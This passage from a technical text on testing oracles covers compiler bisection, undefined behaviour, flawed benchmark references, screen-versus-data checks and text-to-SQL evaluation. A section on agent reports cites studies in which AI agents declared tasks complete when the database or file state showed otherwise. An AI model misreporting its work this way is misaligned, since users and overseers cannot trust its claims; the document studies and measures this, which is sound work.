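| 4 | 1, 2 and 5 to 8 | Works | The missing file is 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 3 and 5 to 8 | Fails | File 3 is one of the pair |
| 6 | 3, 5 and 6 | Fails | The other is 5 or 6 |
| 7 | 3 and 5 | Works | The other is 6 |
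| 8 | 3 and 6 | Fails | Confirms the pair |

Simple halving cannot continue after build 3, because both halves work. The search can continue by keeping one half with the new compiler while searching the other. Trying every pair would also work for eight files, which have only 28 pairs, but 3,000 files have about 4.5 million pairs.

A pair can fail like this when two files exchange data. Suppose file 3 passes a 32-bit number to file 6 in a 64-bit register. On 64-bit x86 Linux, the sender may leave anything in the unused half of the register. Suppose GCC's code clears that half when sending and ignores it when receiving, while the new compiler's code leaves junk there when sending and reads the whole register when receiving. The kernel then fails only if the new compiler compiled both files. After finding the pair, somebody still has to work out that the mistake is in file 6, which shouldn't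 read the unused half.

### What the method assumes about GCC

The search attributes any failure to the code compiled by the new compiler, so it depends on GCC having compiled its own share correctly. GCC does have bugs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 new bugs, found over three years of testing compilers with random programs from a generator called Csmith. Every compiler tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. But Carlini only needed GCC to compile the Linux kernel correctly, and people have run kernels compiled with GCC for decades.

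The method also assumes that code from the two compilers can work together. If the new compiler consistently arranged data in memory differently from GCC, a kernel built entirely with it might work while every mixed kernel failed. And the test has to give the same result each time. A kernel that crashes on one boot in ten will usually pass, and each false pass sends the search to the wrong files.

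Whether a failure is the fault of the compiler or the code it compiles can depend on what the compiler is for. The Linux source code relies on GCC's behaviour in places where the C standard prescribes nothing, so a compiler could follow the standard exactly and still produce a kernel that doesn't start. George Necula, who wrote a tool for analysing C, complained that Linux's developers worked "without any respect for the standard". Carlini wanted a compiler that could build Linux, so for his purposes whatever GCC did was correct. If he had wanted one that followed the standard, he would sometimes have had to blame the kernel.

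### What a working kernel leaves untested

The test did not cover some of the new compiler's output. On x86 machines, Linux starts with 16-bit code that must fit in 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version was more than 60 kilobytes, so GCC compiles that code instead. Carlini's demonstration also used GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, because the generated ones still had bugs.

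A kernel can also start without using most of its code, and a wrong number may not crash it. Regehr (2026) measured how much this matters. John Regehr's research group produced the program generators Csmith and YARPGen. YARPGen predicts what each of its programs should print, so it needs no second compiler. Carlini's compiler could build Linux and passed 99% of most test suites, but a report on GitHub had found that it mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

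One of the failing programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3 and should print 1119164001. The first number is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, and one of the bugs Regehr lists is that the compiler treated such numbers as if they fit the signed range when dividing by a constant. He describes most of the bugs as mistakes people make when they write a C compiler without reading the standard carefully.

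Regehr passed each bug to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the established compilers GCC and LLVM as references. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from each generator produced no further errors. By the rule of three, the compiler being tested now mistranslates at most about 0.0015% of the programs that each generator produces. The bound doesn't cover the parts of C that the generators never use, where Regehr expects more bugs. He also didn't try to judge whether the fixes were good.

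### Inputs with no defined answer

Before giving a failing program to Codex, Regehr shrank it to a few lines with C-Vise, a tool that removes pieces of a program as long as what remains still triggers the bug. If C-Vise removes the line that gives a variable its value, the program has undefined behaviour, and two correct compilers may print different numbers. C-Vise then keeps shrinking a program that no longer shows a bug. This happened once, and Codex changed the compiler to fix a bug that didn't exist. Regehr noticed and threw the change away.

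Undefined behaviour can look quite harmless. Take a C function that tests whether

*x* + 1 > *x*

for a signed 32-bit integer. At *x* = 2,147,483,647, the largest value, the addition overflows, and the C standard prescribes no result. Without optimisation, the sum usually wraps round to a large negative number and the function answers no. An optimising compiler may assume that overflow never happens and answer yes. A Rust translation may stop with an error. None of these is wrong, so a difference between the C and the Rust here is a false alarm.

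Hassnain needed a way to remove such cases from the re-test of C-to-Rust translators, which found 160 defects. He counted a divergence only if the C program passed three checks on the same input:

1. It ran without a complaint from two *sanitizers*, in builds from both GCC and Clang. A sanitizer is a compiler option that adds checks to the running program. One of the two reports invalid uses of memory, such as reading past the end of an array, and the other reports operations such as signed overflow.
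2. It gave identical results at three optimisation levels, from none to the level that many programs use for release.
3. It gave identical results whether the compiler treated the type `char` as signed or unsigned.

If one of these runs failed or timed out, he didn't count the input.

The second check looks for variables that the program reads before setting, which the memory sanitizer doesn't detect. Such a variable holds whatever was left in memory, which often changes with the optimisation level. The third check concerns whether `char` is signed, which C leaves to the compiler. A byte of 233 is 233 as an unsigned `char` and −23 as a signed one, so a text decoder can be right on one machine and wrong on another. One of the translated libraries differed from its original for this reason, and Hassnain left that difference out.

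He started with 180 possible defects. He dropped 12 because the C had undefined behaviour or because the input broke a condition stated in the original program, for example in a comment. He dropped three more under narrower rules that he added after seeing the cases, which is a reason for some caution. Four were hangs or build failures, and he couldn't confirm the cause of another.

The filter can keep cases it should exclude and exclude cases that matter. The sanitizers missed one C program's read of old data from its stack, so Hassnain had to exclude that case by hand. A translation of `uniq`, a utility that removes repeated lines, crashed while the C version worked, but the rule excludes the crash because the C version adds zero to a null pointer on every input. That is undefined in the version of C he used, although it almost never causes trouble. Someone who uses `uniq` every day would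 surely call the crash a bug, so a team replacing a working program may want to look at such cases separately instead of deleting them.

### Recorded answers that the original doesn't give

The reference can be wrong even when the input is valid. AdaTrans, one of the translators in the re-test, repairs its Rust code until the output matches a recorded answer for each programming problem. Hassnain ran the original C programs on the same problems and found that for 7 of 100, the C program doesn't give the recorded answer, so no translation could match both. Three of the nine AdaTrans translations that he lists as defective match the recorded answer, so they are wrong only if the goal was to reproduce the C program's behavior.

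The opposite happened with His2Trans, another of the translators. In one function, its Rust is right and the original C is wrong. Hassnain counts this as a defect because His2Trans is claimed to preserve the C's behaviour. That classification is consistent with the claim, but a developer who changed the Rust to match the C would reintroduce the bug.

Running the reference against its own recorded answers would have exposed the seven conflicts before anyone translated anything. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) made this check a condition of their experiment in *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return*. They first ran the reference solutions in HumanEvalPlus, an extended test suite for the 164 HumanEval tasks, through the suite's own tests. All but one passed. The one that failed should find a number at which a polynomial equals zero, but its answer was too far off on 7 of 788 added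 inputs. For one of these it returned about 0.049, where the polynomial is about −143. The researchers stopped that round of the experiment before generating any code.

Anyone can show that this reference is wrong, without another program's answer, by substituting the number back into the polynomial, but most tasks have no such check.

### Tests that reject the correct program

Usami and colleagues also measured how often a model's own tests reject good code. They asked two models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and gpt-oss-120b, to solve 32 tasks four times each and to write at least three tests with every solution. In 54 of the 256 attempts, the program passed the whole HumanEvalPlus suite but failed the model's own tests.

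To see which side was at fault, they replaced each of the 54 programs with the benchmark's reference solution and left the tests unchanged. The reference solution failed in 53 cases, so the model's program almost never caused the rejection.

It would be easy to conclude that 53 sets of tests expected wrong answers, but Usami and colleagues warn against this, and they looked into the causes:

| Error when the tests ran on the reference | Cases |
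|---|---|
| The test couldn't find the file it wanted to load | 23 |
| The script asked to exit | 2 |
| The result didn't match the expected value | 28 |

The failures in the first group don't show whether the expected values were wrong. These tests tried to load the program from a file, usually called `solution`, but the prompt did not specify a file name, and the harness ran the program and tests together as a single script. When Usami and colleagues made the program available under that name, 21 of the 23 references passed. The program and most of the tests were therefore fine, and the problem was in how the harness combined them.

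Some of the 28 mismatches contain wrong expected values. One test checks a function that sums the character codes of the capital letters in a text. In "woArBld", the capitals are A (65) and B (66), so the answer is 131. The expected value in the test is 213, because the model also counted a capital R (82) that isn't there. In another test, the middle two of six numbers are 6 and 10, so the median is 8, but the expected value is 15. Two scripts require the rounded average of 1 and 2 to be both 1 and 2 in binary, which no program can satisfy.

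Across these 28 cases, 34 expected values differed from the reference's answer. Three came from inputs that the task doesn't allow, and two were within the benchmark's rounding tolerance, which leaves 29 real disagreements. Usami and colleagues picked these cases because something had already gone wrong, so the count doesn't show how often models write bad tests in general.

A filter that kept only programs with enough of these tests, all of them passing, would still have discarded 63 programs that pass the benchmark and kept 11 that fail it. Supplying the missing file reduced the 63 to 43. At least one of the 11 is also debatable, because the program counts 1.0 as an integer, the benchmark doesn't, and a person could reasonably read the task either way.

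If an agent repairs its code until its own tests pass, a wrong expected value in a test is worse than a false alarm, because the agent may break a correct program to match it. Running the tests on a trusted reference first would prevent this. A team without a reference can at least work out a few expected values by hand and look for tests that contradict each other.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

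Tests written by people can have the same fault. SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark made from past changes to real software projects. A model reads a description of a change, writes the code, and passes if hidden tests succeed. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation and estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

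An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. AI agents with access to the code and tests examined each one several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

OpenAI sorts the problems into four kinds:

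| Problem | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details that the description never mentions | Rejects correct code |
| The description leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce | Rejects correct code |
| The description is misleading or contradicts the tests | Rejects correct code |
| The tests check too little of the change | Accepts incomplete code |

The first kind occurs because a developer wrote the tests to check one particular change, so they may require a certain function name or error message even though others would work just as well. The reference solution is that original change, so it passes and doesn't reveal the problem. Someone has to come up with a different correct solution and see whether the tests accept it.

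The engineers and agents disagreed most about weak tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in only 4.1%. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgement overlapped with the categories the agents had flagged. The two reviews weren't completely independent, since the engineers could read the automatic analysis after forming a first opinion. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so if the filter missed broken ones among the other 445, the true share of broken tasks is higher than either review's figure.

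Models can pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The tests may have been weak, or the model may have guessed the unstated details or seen the original code in training. A score of 80% therefore contains errors in both directions, and subtracting the broken share wouldn't correct it. OpenAI has an interest in how people read these scores, but its conclusion also casts doubt on the high ones.

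### Ranking divergences with a language model

A good harness can produce divergences faster than people can investigate them. In *CornerCase*, Singha, Qian and colleagues (2026) describe a way to decide which to read first. They tested 38 programs, including web servers and mail servers, that implement five internet protocols. GPT-5 read the official standards, picked out individual rules and wrote test inputs just inside and just outside each one. The harness sent each input to all the programs that implement the relevant protocol and recorded any difference in their replies.

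GPT-5 then scored each divergence from 0 to 10 on how likely it was that at least one program broke the standard. Singha and colleagues generally kept divergences that scored 8 or more. They grouped the divergences by rule and by side of the rule's boundary, then examined the highest-scoring one in each group by hand.

| Protocol | Divergences | Above the threshold | Left after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
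| SMTP (sending mail) | 526 | 84 | 54 |
| HTTP (web pages) | 297 | 75 | 42 |
| DNS (internet names) | 156 | 28 | 23 |
| BGP (routes between networks) | 64 | 25 | 20 |
| QUIC (encrypted connections) | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 1,059 | 218 | 144 |

People therefore had to examine 144 cases instead of 1,059. From these, Singha and colleagues reported 42 bugs, of which developers had acknowledged 26 and fixed 18. The team dropped other cases because the difference came from configuration or the standard allowed both replies.

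Judging a divergence by the standard can show which side is wrong even when most implementations are wrong, which counting votes can't do. When a mail client started a second message before finishing the first, most of the servers refused and one, Mailpit, accepted. The standard forbids this, so the majority was right. But three of the five web servers returned files for requests with invalid host names, which they should have refused. If all three did so on the same request, a vote would have marked the two correct servers as wrong.

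The accuracy of the scores is much less clear. The 26 acknowledged bugs show that the method finds real bugs, but they had already passed a human review, so they don't measure the model's accuracy. Singha and colleagues give no error rate and don't report reading any of the 841 divergences below the threshold. GPT-5 also wrote the tests, so if it misread a rule, it could misjudge the result in the same way. Grouping can also hide bugs, because two servers can break the same rule through unrelated bugs, and a person who reads only the top case may miss one of them.

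A small random sample would answer much of this. If someone read 100 of the 841 and found no bugs, the rule of three would put the share of bugs below 3%, or at most about 25 missed bugs. Hassnain, who also used an AI assistant to sort divergences, did include rejected cases in his blind check of 12, though only three. One of the three was a real defect, and he put it back into the count.

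## Comparing what is displayed with what is computed

A test harness can compare the values a program shows on screen, which testers call the *visible state*, with the same values in memory or storage, which they call the *computed state*. This comparison needs no second program, but it isn't very independent, because the screen gets its values from the program under test.

### One shopping cart in four layers

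Suppose an online shop's cart shows three items at $19.99 each and a total of $59.97, while the order in the shop's database has only two items. The number of items exists in four layers:

1. The *stored data* is the order in the database. A harness reads it with a query.
2. The *state in memory* is the running page's own copy of the cart. A harness reads it through a *test interface*, extra code that gives tests access to the program's variables.
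3. The *page description* lists the text, buttons and images to draw. A browser keeps this list as a tree called the Document Object Model (DOM), and many games keep a similar *scene description*.
4. The *pixels* are the finished image, which a harness captures as a screenshot.

Say the customer had two items and pressed a button to add a third. The page raised its own count to three straight away and sent the change to the server, which failed to save it. The screen alone gives no hint of this, because 3 × $19.99 is indeed $59.97. A harness that compares each layer with the next finds that the first mismatch is between memory and the database, so the fault is in saving the order. Other faults leave different patterns:

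| Fault | Stored | In memory | Page description | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The third item was never saved | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| An item was removed, but the page didn't update | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| The number is white on a white background | 3 | 3 | 3 | Nothing visible |
| The customer chose two, but the program recorded three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the last row all four layers agree, so comparing them can't reveal the mistake. In the first row, the customer wanted three items, so the database is wrong even though the shop will ship the two it contains. Changing the screen to show two would make the layers agree, but the order would still be wrong.

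### Reading the two sides separately

Defold's *Automated testing and verification*, a manual for a game engine, gives a short example of how to collect a value from memory and a picture to compare it with. A script finds the play button, clicks it, waits up to five seconds for the program to report that the game has started, and then takes a screenshot.

To compare what is displayed with what is computed, a test harness has to turn the picture back into data. *Applied Awareness* (2020) describes an interface that converts a screenshot of a warning display into JSON, a text format for structured data, and compares the result with the JSON that the program was supposed to display. The developers planted a bug that made the display miss changes between "caution" and "danger". Checking each warning level on its own would not have revealed the bug, because it appears only when one level follows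 the other. Bugs that leave a display out of date often appear only when the data changes, so a harness should test sequences of changes as well as single screens.

These faults are common in real software. *WebTestPilot* (2026) reports eight bugs on a China Mobile platform for building business applications, five of which involved the link between the screen and the data. In one, a search form's list of warehouses didn't match the warehouses that existed. *PropGen* (2026) found 25 new bugs in mobile apps, including a reminder icon that didn't appear after the user set a reminder and song lyrics that didn't change after the user saved new ones.

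Sometimes a harness can compare a screen with its own earlier state. For example, rotating a phone and rotating it back shouldn't erase a half-written message. *Data Loss Detector* (2020) records the screen before and after an action that should change nothing, both as a screenshot and as a list of every element's properties. The list can reveal changes that are hard to see in the screenshot.

### Predicting the picture from the scene description

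Many browser games draw on an HTML5 *canvas*, an area of a web page that a program paints directly. The DOM doesn't list the objects in it, so ordinary web-testing tools can't find them. Macklon, Antoszko and colleagues (2022), in *Automatically Detecting Visual Bugs in HTML5 &lt;canvas&gt; Games*, get round this with the game's own scene description, which gives each object's image file, position, size and rotation. To check a character, their harness does the following:

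1. It freezes the game and saves a screenshot and the scene description from the same moment.
2. It takes the character's original image file, scales and rotates it as the description specifies, and pastes it at the listed position on a blank image.
3. It removes any part that objects in front of the character should hide.
4. It cuts the same area out of the screenshot and measures how similar the two pictures are.

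Macklon and colleagues planted 24 bugs in a small game of their own, such as invisible objects, wrong colours and blurred images, and ran each version ten times. With three of the four similarity measures, their method caught every bug in every run. Comparing whole screenshots with earlier ones caught only 44.6%, and detected an invisible main character in only one of ten runs. Objects in the game move at random, and that movement can change more pixels than a bug does.

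The perfect score comes from one game and covers only caught and missed bugs. Macklon and colleagues set each similarity limit at the worst score from ten bug-free runs, but they don't report a false-alarm rate on new runs. If a new bug-free run is comparable to those ten, it has up to a 1 in 11 chance of scoring worse than all of them and causing a false alarm.

The method also assumes the scene description is right. In the cart example, the page description contains a 3, so the harness would predict a picture of a 3 and find one. It would detect the white number on a white background only if the description gave a different colour.

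It also doesn't work for graphics that a program draws from formulas, because there is no image file to start from. *Exploring the Capabilities of Vision-Language Models to Detect Visual Bugs* (Macklon and Bezemer, 2025) tested GPT-4o on such graphics, using 100 screenshots from 20 applications, 80 of them with a planted bug. Given a description of the application, a list of bug types and a bug-free screenshot for comparison, GPT-4o was right 39% of the time, while always answering "no bug" would have scored 20%. It correctly passed 95% to 100% of the bug-free screenshots, so it must have missed about three-quarters of the bugs.

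### Comparing with an approved screenshot

A more common method is to compare each new screenshot with one that a person has approved, often called a *golden* image. According to Android Developers, Google's guide for app programmers, one comparison covers colours, margins, sizes and fonts at once, but a failed test doesn't always mean there is an error. The programmer has to decide whether to fix the code or approve the new screenshot.

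An approved screenshot is a weaker reference than the computed state because it records only how the screen looked on one occasion. Suppose somebody approved a screenshot of a cart with three items and a total of $59.97 while saving still worked. The faulty cart now produces the same screenshot, so the test passes even though the order has two items. If the shop raises the price of each item to $20.99, the test fails even though the program is right.

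Small drawing differences between operating systems cause more false alarms. Programmers can allow for these differences with a tolerance, but a wrong number may change so few pixels that the test still passes. On a screen of 1,280 by 720 pixels, a digit that fits in a box of 10 by 16 covers at most 0.017% of the image. If the test allows 0.1% of the pixels to differ, it will accept a 2 in place of a 3.

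Electronic Arts takes the opposite approach for Frostbite, the engine behind many of its games. In *Testing Rendering Code at Frostbite*, Valdés (2024) explains that a test fails if even one pixel differs enough, because a single black pixel in the middle of the sun would look terrible. To make this strict limit workable, the team keeps separate approved images for each platform and type of graphics hardware, 32,849 in all. Valdés says testing is always at least slightly painful, but thinks it is worthwhile because it catches many faults before they affect anyone.

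A designer's mock-up is a more independent reference because it doesn't come from the program. *GUIPilot* (2025) compared a trading app with 19 mock-ups and found differences including nine missing elements, three wrong texts and five wrong colour schemes. The researchers first had to discard some out-of-date mock-ups. A mock-up also can't be used to check whether the total is right for a particular customer, only whether it appears in the right place.

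### Vision models as readers of the screen

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, can read a screen without access to the program's internals. Taesiri, Ghildyal and colleagues (2025), in *VideoGameQA-Bench*, measured how well 16 models do this on images and videos from games. These are the best results for four of the tasks with still images:

| Task | Best accuracy | Model |
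|---|---|---|
| Checking details of a scene | 53.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Reading menus, charts and other interface elements | 40.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Comparing two images while ignoring permitted changes | 45.2% | o4-mini |
| Deciding whether an image contains a glitch | 82.8% | GPT-4o |

The last figure looks much better than the others, but one model scored 46.7% by calling nearly every image a glitch. Taesiri and colleagues also warn that false alarms could overwhelm testers, since most images from a real game contain no glitch. The models read plain text and simple menus fairly well but had more trouble with large tables, progress bars and maps.

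Lu, Senchenko and colleagues (2026) ran a newer test in *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?*, giving GPT-4.1 mini 19,738 frames from 41 hours of video recorded during Electronic Arts' automated game tests. On average, half of the frames it flagged in a video had a real bug, and 72% of its answers were right. Having a second model review the answers, with similar past bug reports as context, raised these figures to at most 57% and 75%. Nearly half of the bugs it found were error messages on the screen, which ordinary text-recognition software could also read.

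Lu and colleagues don't give the share of bugs that the model missed, but it was probably high. The model flagged 2,002 frames, about 1,000 of them wrongly. An accuracy of 72% means about 5,500 wrong answers in total, so the other 4,500 would be frames with bugs that the model passed, or over 80% of all frames with bugs. This is a rough estimate, because the published figures are averages over videos of different lengths.

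These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may read screens better. Defold's advice to treat a vision model's opinion as an additional signal still seems sensible. For the cart, an engineer could ask the model only to copy the number of items and the total, then use ordinary code to compare them with the database. The prompt shouldn't include the expected values, because the model might repeat them instead of reading the screen.

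### Checking an agent's report against the final state

AI agents now operate websites and desktop programs for people, and they usually finish with a report such as "your return request has been submitted". The report and any success message on the screen are visible state. The computed state is what the database or file system contains afterwards.

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) scores agents on this final state alone. Each of its 519 tasks lists the changes that the agent must make and the data that it must leave alone. For "mark all five unread invoice emails as read", an agent fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five plus an unrelated one. In 336 of the 3,037 failures that the researchers classified, the agent made every required change but broke a rule about what to leave alone.

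Researchers ran each task once on a normal website and once with a deliberate obstacle. In some tasks, the website reported success without saving anything. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order's status. Agents failed 70% of the 504 runs with forged success messages. Across all the obstacles, the six agents that read pages as text had failed 54% to 85% of the runs they declared finished, depending on the model. These rates are a poor guide to everyday websites, which seldom forge success messages. The obstacles lowered people's pass rate on a first attempt by 10 percentage points, compared with 18 to 28 for the agents.

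Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents' reports are wrong when nobody has tampered with the system, using 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. The final database was wrong in 1,730 conversations. In 616 of these (36% of failures, or 6% of all conversations), the agent claimed in its last message that it had completed the task.

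Customers most need to know how often a claim of success is false. If the agents also claimed success in all 8,146 conversations that went well, about 7% of their success claims were false. The share was about 11% to 12% for airline and retail tasks and 0.4% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This check may explain the low share, but telecom was the only domain that had one, and it also differs from the others in other ways. Advani labeled the messages by searching for phrases such as "has been processed", and 91.5% of the labels matched in a manual check of 200.

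Asking another language model to judge the conversation is a poor substitute for checking the database. Advani tested five models as judges and scored them by how often they rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The best judge scored 0.64, and only when Advani removed the agent's closing message, which suggests that confident wording misleads judges.

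The final-state check must cover the file's contents as well as whether the save succeeded. *OSReward* (2026) includes a spreadsheet task in which the agent entered a plausible formula and saved the file, but the formula returned zero from nonzero source data. The check must also cover the correct location. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its code and reported "Done". The change request it was meant to update was linked to a branch in the contributor's copy, but the agent had uploaded the code to a new branch of the main project.

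### Animation, delays and rounding

The visible and computed states can differ for harmless reasons. If the harness reads a moving character's position and takes the screenshot a moment later, the two won't match. Macklon and colleagues avoid this by freezing the frame, and Frostbite's team recommends a mode that makes the engine produce the same picture every time.

A cart may also show three items for half a second before the server saves the third. A fixed pause before the comparison is unreliable because a test that works on a programmer's computer may fail on a busy server. Valdés and the Defold manual recommend waiting for a specific event or state instead, and the manual adds a time limit. The harness could wait until the server has answered the request and then compare the cart's two counts.

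Waiting until the two sides agree is risky because the agreement may not last. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to repair a database while a hidden process broke it again about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported a fix after a trial write succeeded in the short gap before the fault returned. All 11 runs failed a later check of the outcome. A harness should therefore read the state again after a delay, particularly if another process could undo the change.

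Rounding causes false alarms when the screen shows fewer digits than the program stores. If the stored total is $2.625 and the screen shows $2.63, the harness should round the stored value by the required rule and check that the result exactly matches the screen. If it uses the program's own rounding function, the comparison won't catch mistakes in that function. The harness also shouldn't add up rounded numbers from the screen. Three equal shares appear as 33% each, which adds up to 99%, but a displayed total of 100% is correct.

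### Wrong values that the screen displays correctly

Suppose the shop has cut its price to $17.99, but the program still stores the old one. The database, memory, page and screen all contain $19.99, so every comparison between them passes. Macklon and colleagues explicitly accept this limit and exclude mistakes in the scene description from their definition of a visual bug.

The final-state checks for agents can catch some of these mistakes because their reference comes from outside the program. Somebody wrote down in advance which five emails the agent should mark, so a wrong choice fails even if the screen matches the database. For the cart, the engineer needs the shop's current price list to work out that three items should cost $53.97, whatever the program has stored.

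## Recomputing query results and statistics

A price list is enough to check one shopping cart, but a monthly sales report adds up thousands of orders, so the practical check is to recalculate its figures from the same data with another database query or another person's program. This is good at exposing mistakes in the first calculation but much worse at exposing mistakes in the data, because both calculations use the same data.

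### Execution accuracy

Companies keep most such data in database tables and retrieve it with queries in a language called SQL. Language models can turn a plain-English question into an SQL query, a task called *text-to-SQL*. Two widely used benchmarks for it, BIRD and Spider, pair each question with a database and a reference query that a person wrote.

The usual score is *execution accuracy*, the share of questions for which the generated query and the reference query give the same result on that one database. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, set out the rule that BIRD uses. A generated query *P* matches the reference *Q* on database *D* if, for every possible row *r*,

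*r* ∈ *P*(*D*) ⇔ *r* ∈ *Q*(*D*).

Two results match if they contain the same rows. This rule accepts queries that reach the same answer in different ways, such as sorting dates and taking the last one instead of asking for the maximum. It also ignores how often a row appears, so a list that includes a customer three times matches a list that includes her once.

The weakness is the single database. Say a manager asks how many customers bought something in March, and the table has three March invoices, for Ada, Ben and Cleo. The correct query counts different customers:

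`SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM invoices WHERE month = 'March'`

A generated query without `DISTINCT` counts invoices instead. Both queries return 3, so the wrong one passes. If Ben had bought twice, the correct query would still return 3 and the wrong one would return 4. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a real case in which a query missing a required `DISTINCT` passed because the benchmark's data had no duplicates.

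Klopfenstein and colleagues found a BIRD question that asks how many male patients with Behçet disease, an inflammatory disorder, met certain conditions. The generated query uses `DISTINCT` to count patients, while the reference query omits it and counts examinations, but both return 2 on BIRD's database. The researchers call the question ambiguous, though it begins "How many male patients", which seems to ask for a count of patients.

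### Testing on several databases

For a query, the test input is a whole database, so trying more inputs means building more databases. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, do this for Spider in three steps:

1. They change one small thing in the reference query at a time, such as replacing `>=` with `>` or 34 with 33. This gives an average of 94 "neighbour" queries per reference.
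2. They fill 1,000 databases with random data, mixing in the values that the reference mentions and values close to them.
3. They keep a database only if it separates the reference from a neighbour that no earlier database separated from it.

This uses mutation analysis to choose the inputs, whereas Hassnain used it to grade a harness. If the reference looks for people aged 34 or over, a database with only people aged 20 and 50 can't distinguish `>= 34` from `> 34`. That requires a database with someone aged exactly 34, and the third step keeps one.

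Spider's original databases failed to distinguish 5% of the neighbour queries from their reference queries. With the new databases, an average of 42 per question, that share fell below 1%. Zhong and colleagues then scored 21 text-to-SQL systems on both the original databases and the larger set. On average, 6.5% of a system's queries passed on the original database but failed on the larger set. The figure was 9.0% for one system, and averaged 11% on the most complex questions. Running the reference queries on one processor takes 75 minutes with the full set and about one minute with the original databases, but the extra accuracy is worth the time.

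The check still misses some differences. Telling "younger than the average dog" from "no older than the average dog" requires a dog of exactly the average age, which random data almost never contains. The neighbours also come from the reference alone, so the search doesn't target special cases that appear only in the generated query. Random data can also include impossible records, such as a basketball game in which team A outscores team B but isn't marked as the winner. Two queries that agree on every real game can then return different results, causing a false alarm.

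### Searching for a database that separates two queries

SpotIt looks for a separating database directly. It works like bounded model checking, with the values in the rows as the unknowns and a limit on the number of rows per table in place of a limit on loops. Take a table with one row, whose `id` is *x*, and two queries that return the `id` if it is above 1 and above 2 respectively. Any *x* that satisfies the first condition but not the second separates them:

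(*x* > 1) ∧ ¬(*x* > 2).

For whole numbers, the only solution is *x* = 2. SpotIt's formulas don't capture every detail of SQL, so it then builds that database and runs both queries on it. Between 93% and 96% of the solver's databases passed this check. Finding one took less than four seconds on average, and the databases are small enough for a person to see at a glance why the queries differ.

Klopfenstein and colleagues applied this to ten systems and 1,533 BIRD questions, with up to five rows per table. Measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The system that had ranked first fell from 71.3% to 58.8%, and to 57.8% when the researchers also tried the databases they had found for the other systems. It then ranked fourth. In all, 207 of its queries had passed on BIRD's database without being equivalent to the reference queries.

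The researchers examined 50 of the 207 differences by hand. They blamed the generated query in 26% of them, an ambiguous question in 10%, and the reference itself in 64%. If that sample is typical, about 54 of the 207 queries were wrong, or 3.5% of the benchmark. The reference was at fault even more often on 36 questions where all ten systems had passed the official test but differed from the reference in the search. It was faulty in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two.

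A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that two queries are equivalent. The difference may appear only with a sixth row, and SpotIt also lets a query's pass stand if the solver times out or doesn't support part of the SQL. Equivalence can also depend on the database software. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) describes two queries that return the same value in SQLite but can return different values in MySQL, so an engineer should compare queries on the software that will run them.

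A language model is a poor replacement for the solver. *The Stochastic Shift* reports that a model wrongly rejected about 32% of correct queries when asked to imagine a database on which two queries would give different results. Running both queries on a database the solver produces shows whether their results really differ, which removes these false alarms.

### Errors in the reference queries

SpotIt's results suggest that many reference queries are wrong, and several audits have counted them. *GBV-SQL* (2025) and *MCI-SQL* (2026) each describe a manual review done alongside a new text-to-SQL system. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) had an AI agent look for errors and people confirm them. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) estimated the error rate using an automatic detector and a hand-checked sample.

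| Audit | Questions | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| *GBV-SQL* | Spider development set | 24% (245 of 1,034) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Spider development set | About 27% (estimate) |
| *MCI-SQL* | BIRD development set | 27% (412 of 1,534) |
| Zhou and colleagues | BIRD development set, November 2025 version | About 37% (estimate) |
| Jin and Zhu | BIRD Mini-Dev, a smaller selection | 53% (263 of 498) |
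| Jin and Zhu | Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider | 63% (76 of 121) |

The rates vary partly because auditors define errors differently. For instance, Jin and Zhu count questions that don't make the output format clear as errors. In Zhou and colleagues' study, even two reviewers using the same definition disagreed on about 14% of the questions before two professors resolved the disagreements. But the lowest rate in the table is still far larger than the one to three points that separate BIRD's top systems.

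Many of the errors come from misunderstanding the data. One reference query in BIRD looks for the slowest lap in a motor race, but it sorts the times as text. In text order, 11:00 comes before 2:05, because 1 comes before 2. This mistake didn't show up with the original data, so Jin and Zhu added a lap of just over 11 minutes when they corrected the question. They added or changed data in this way for six of the 100 questions they corrected or confirmed in a random sample.

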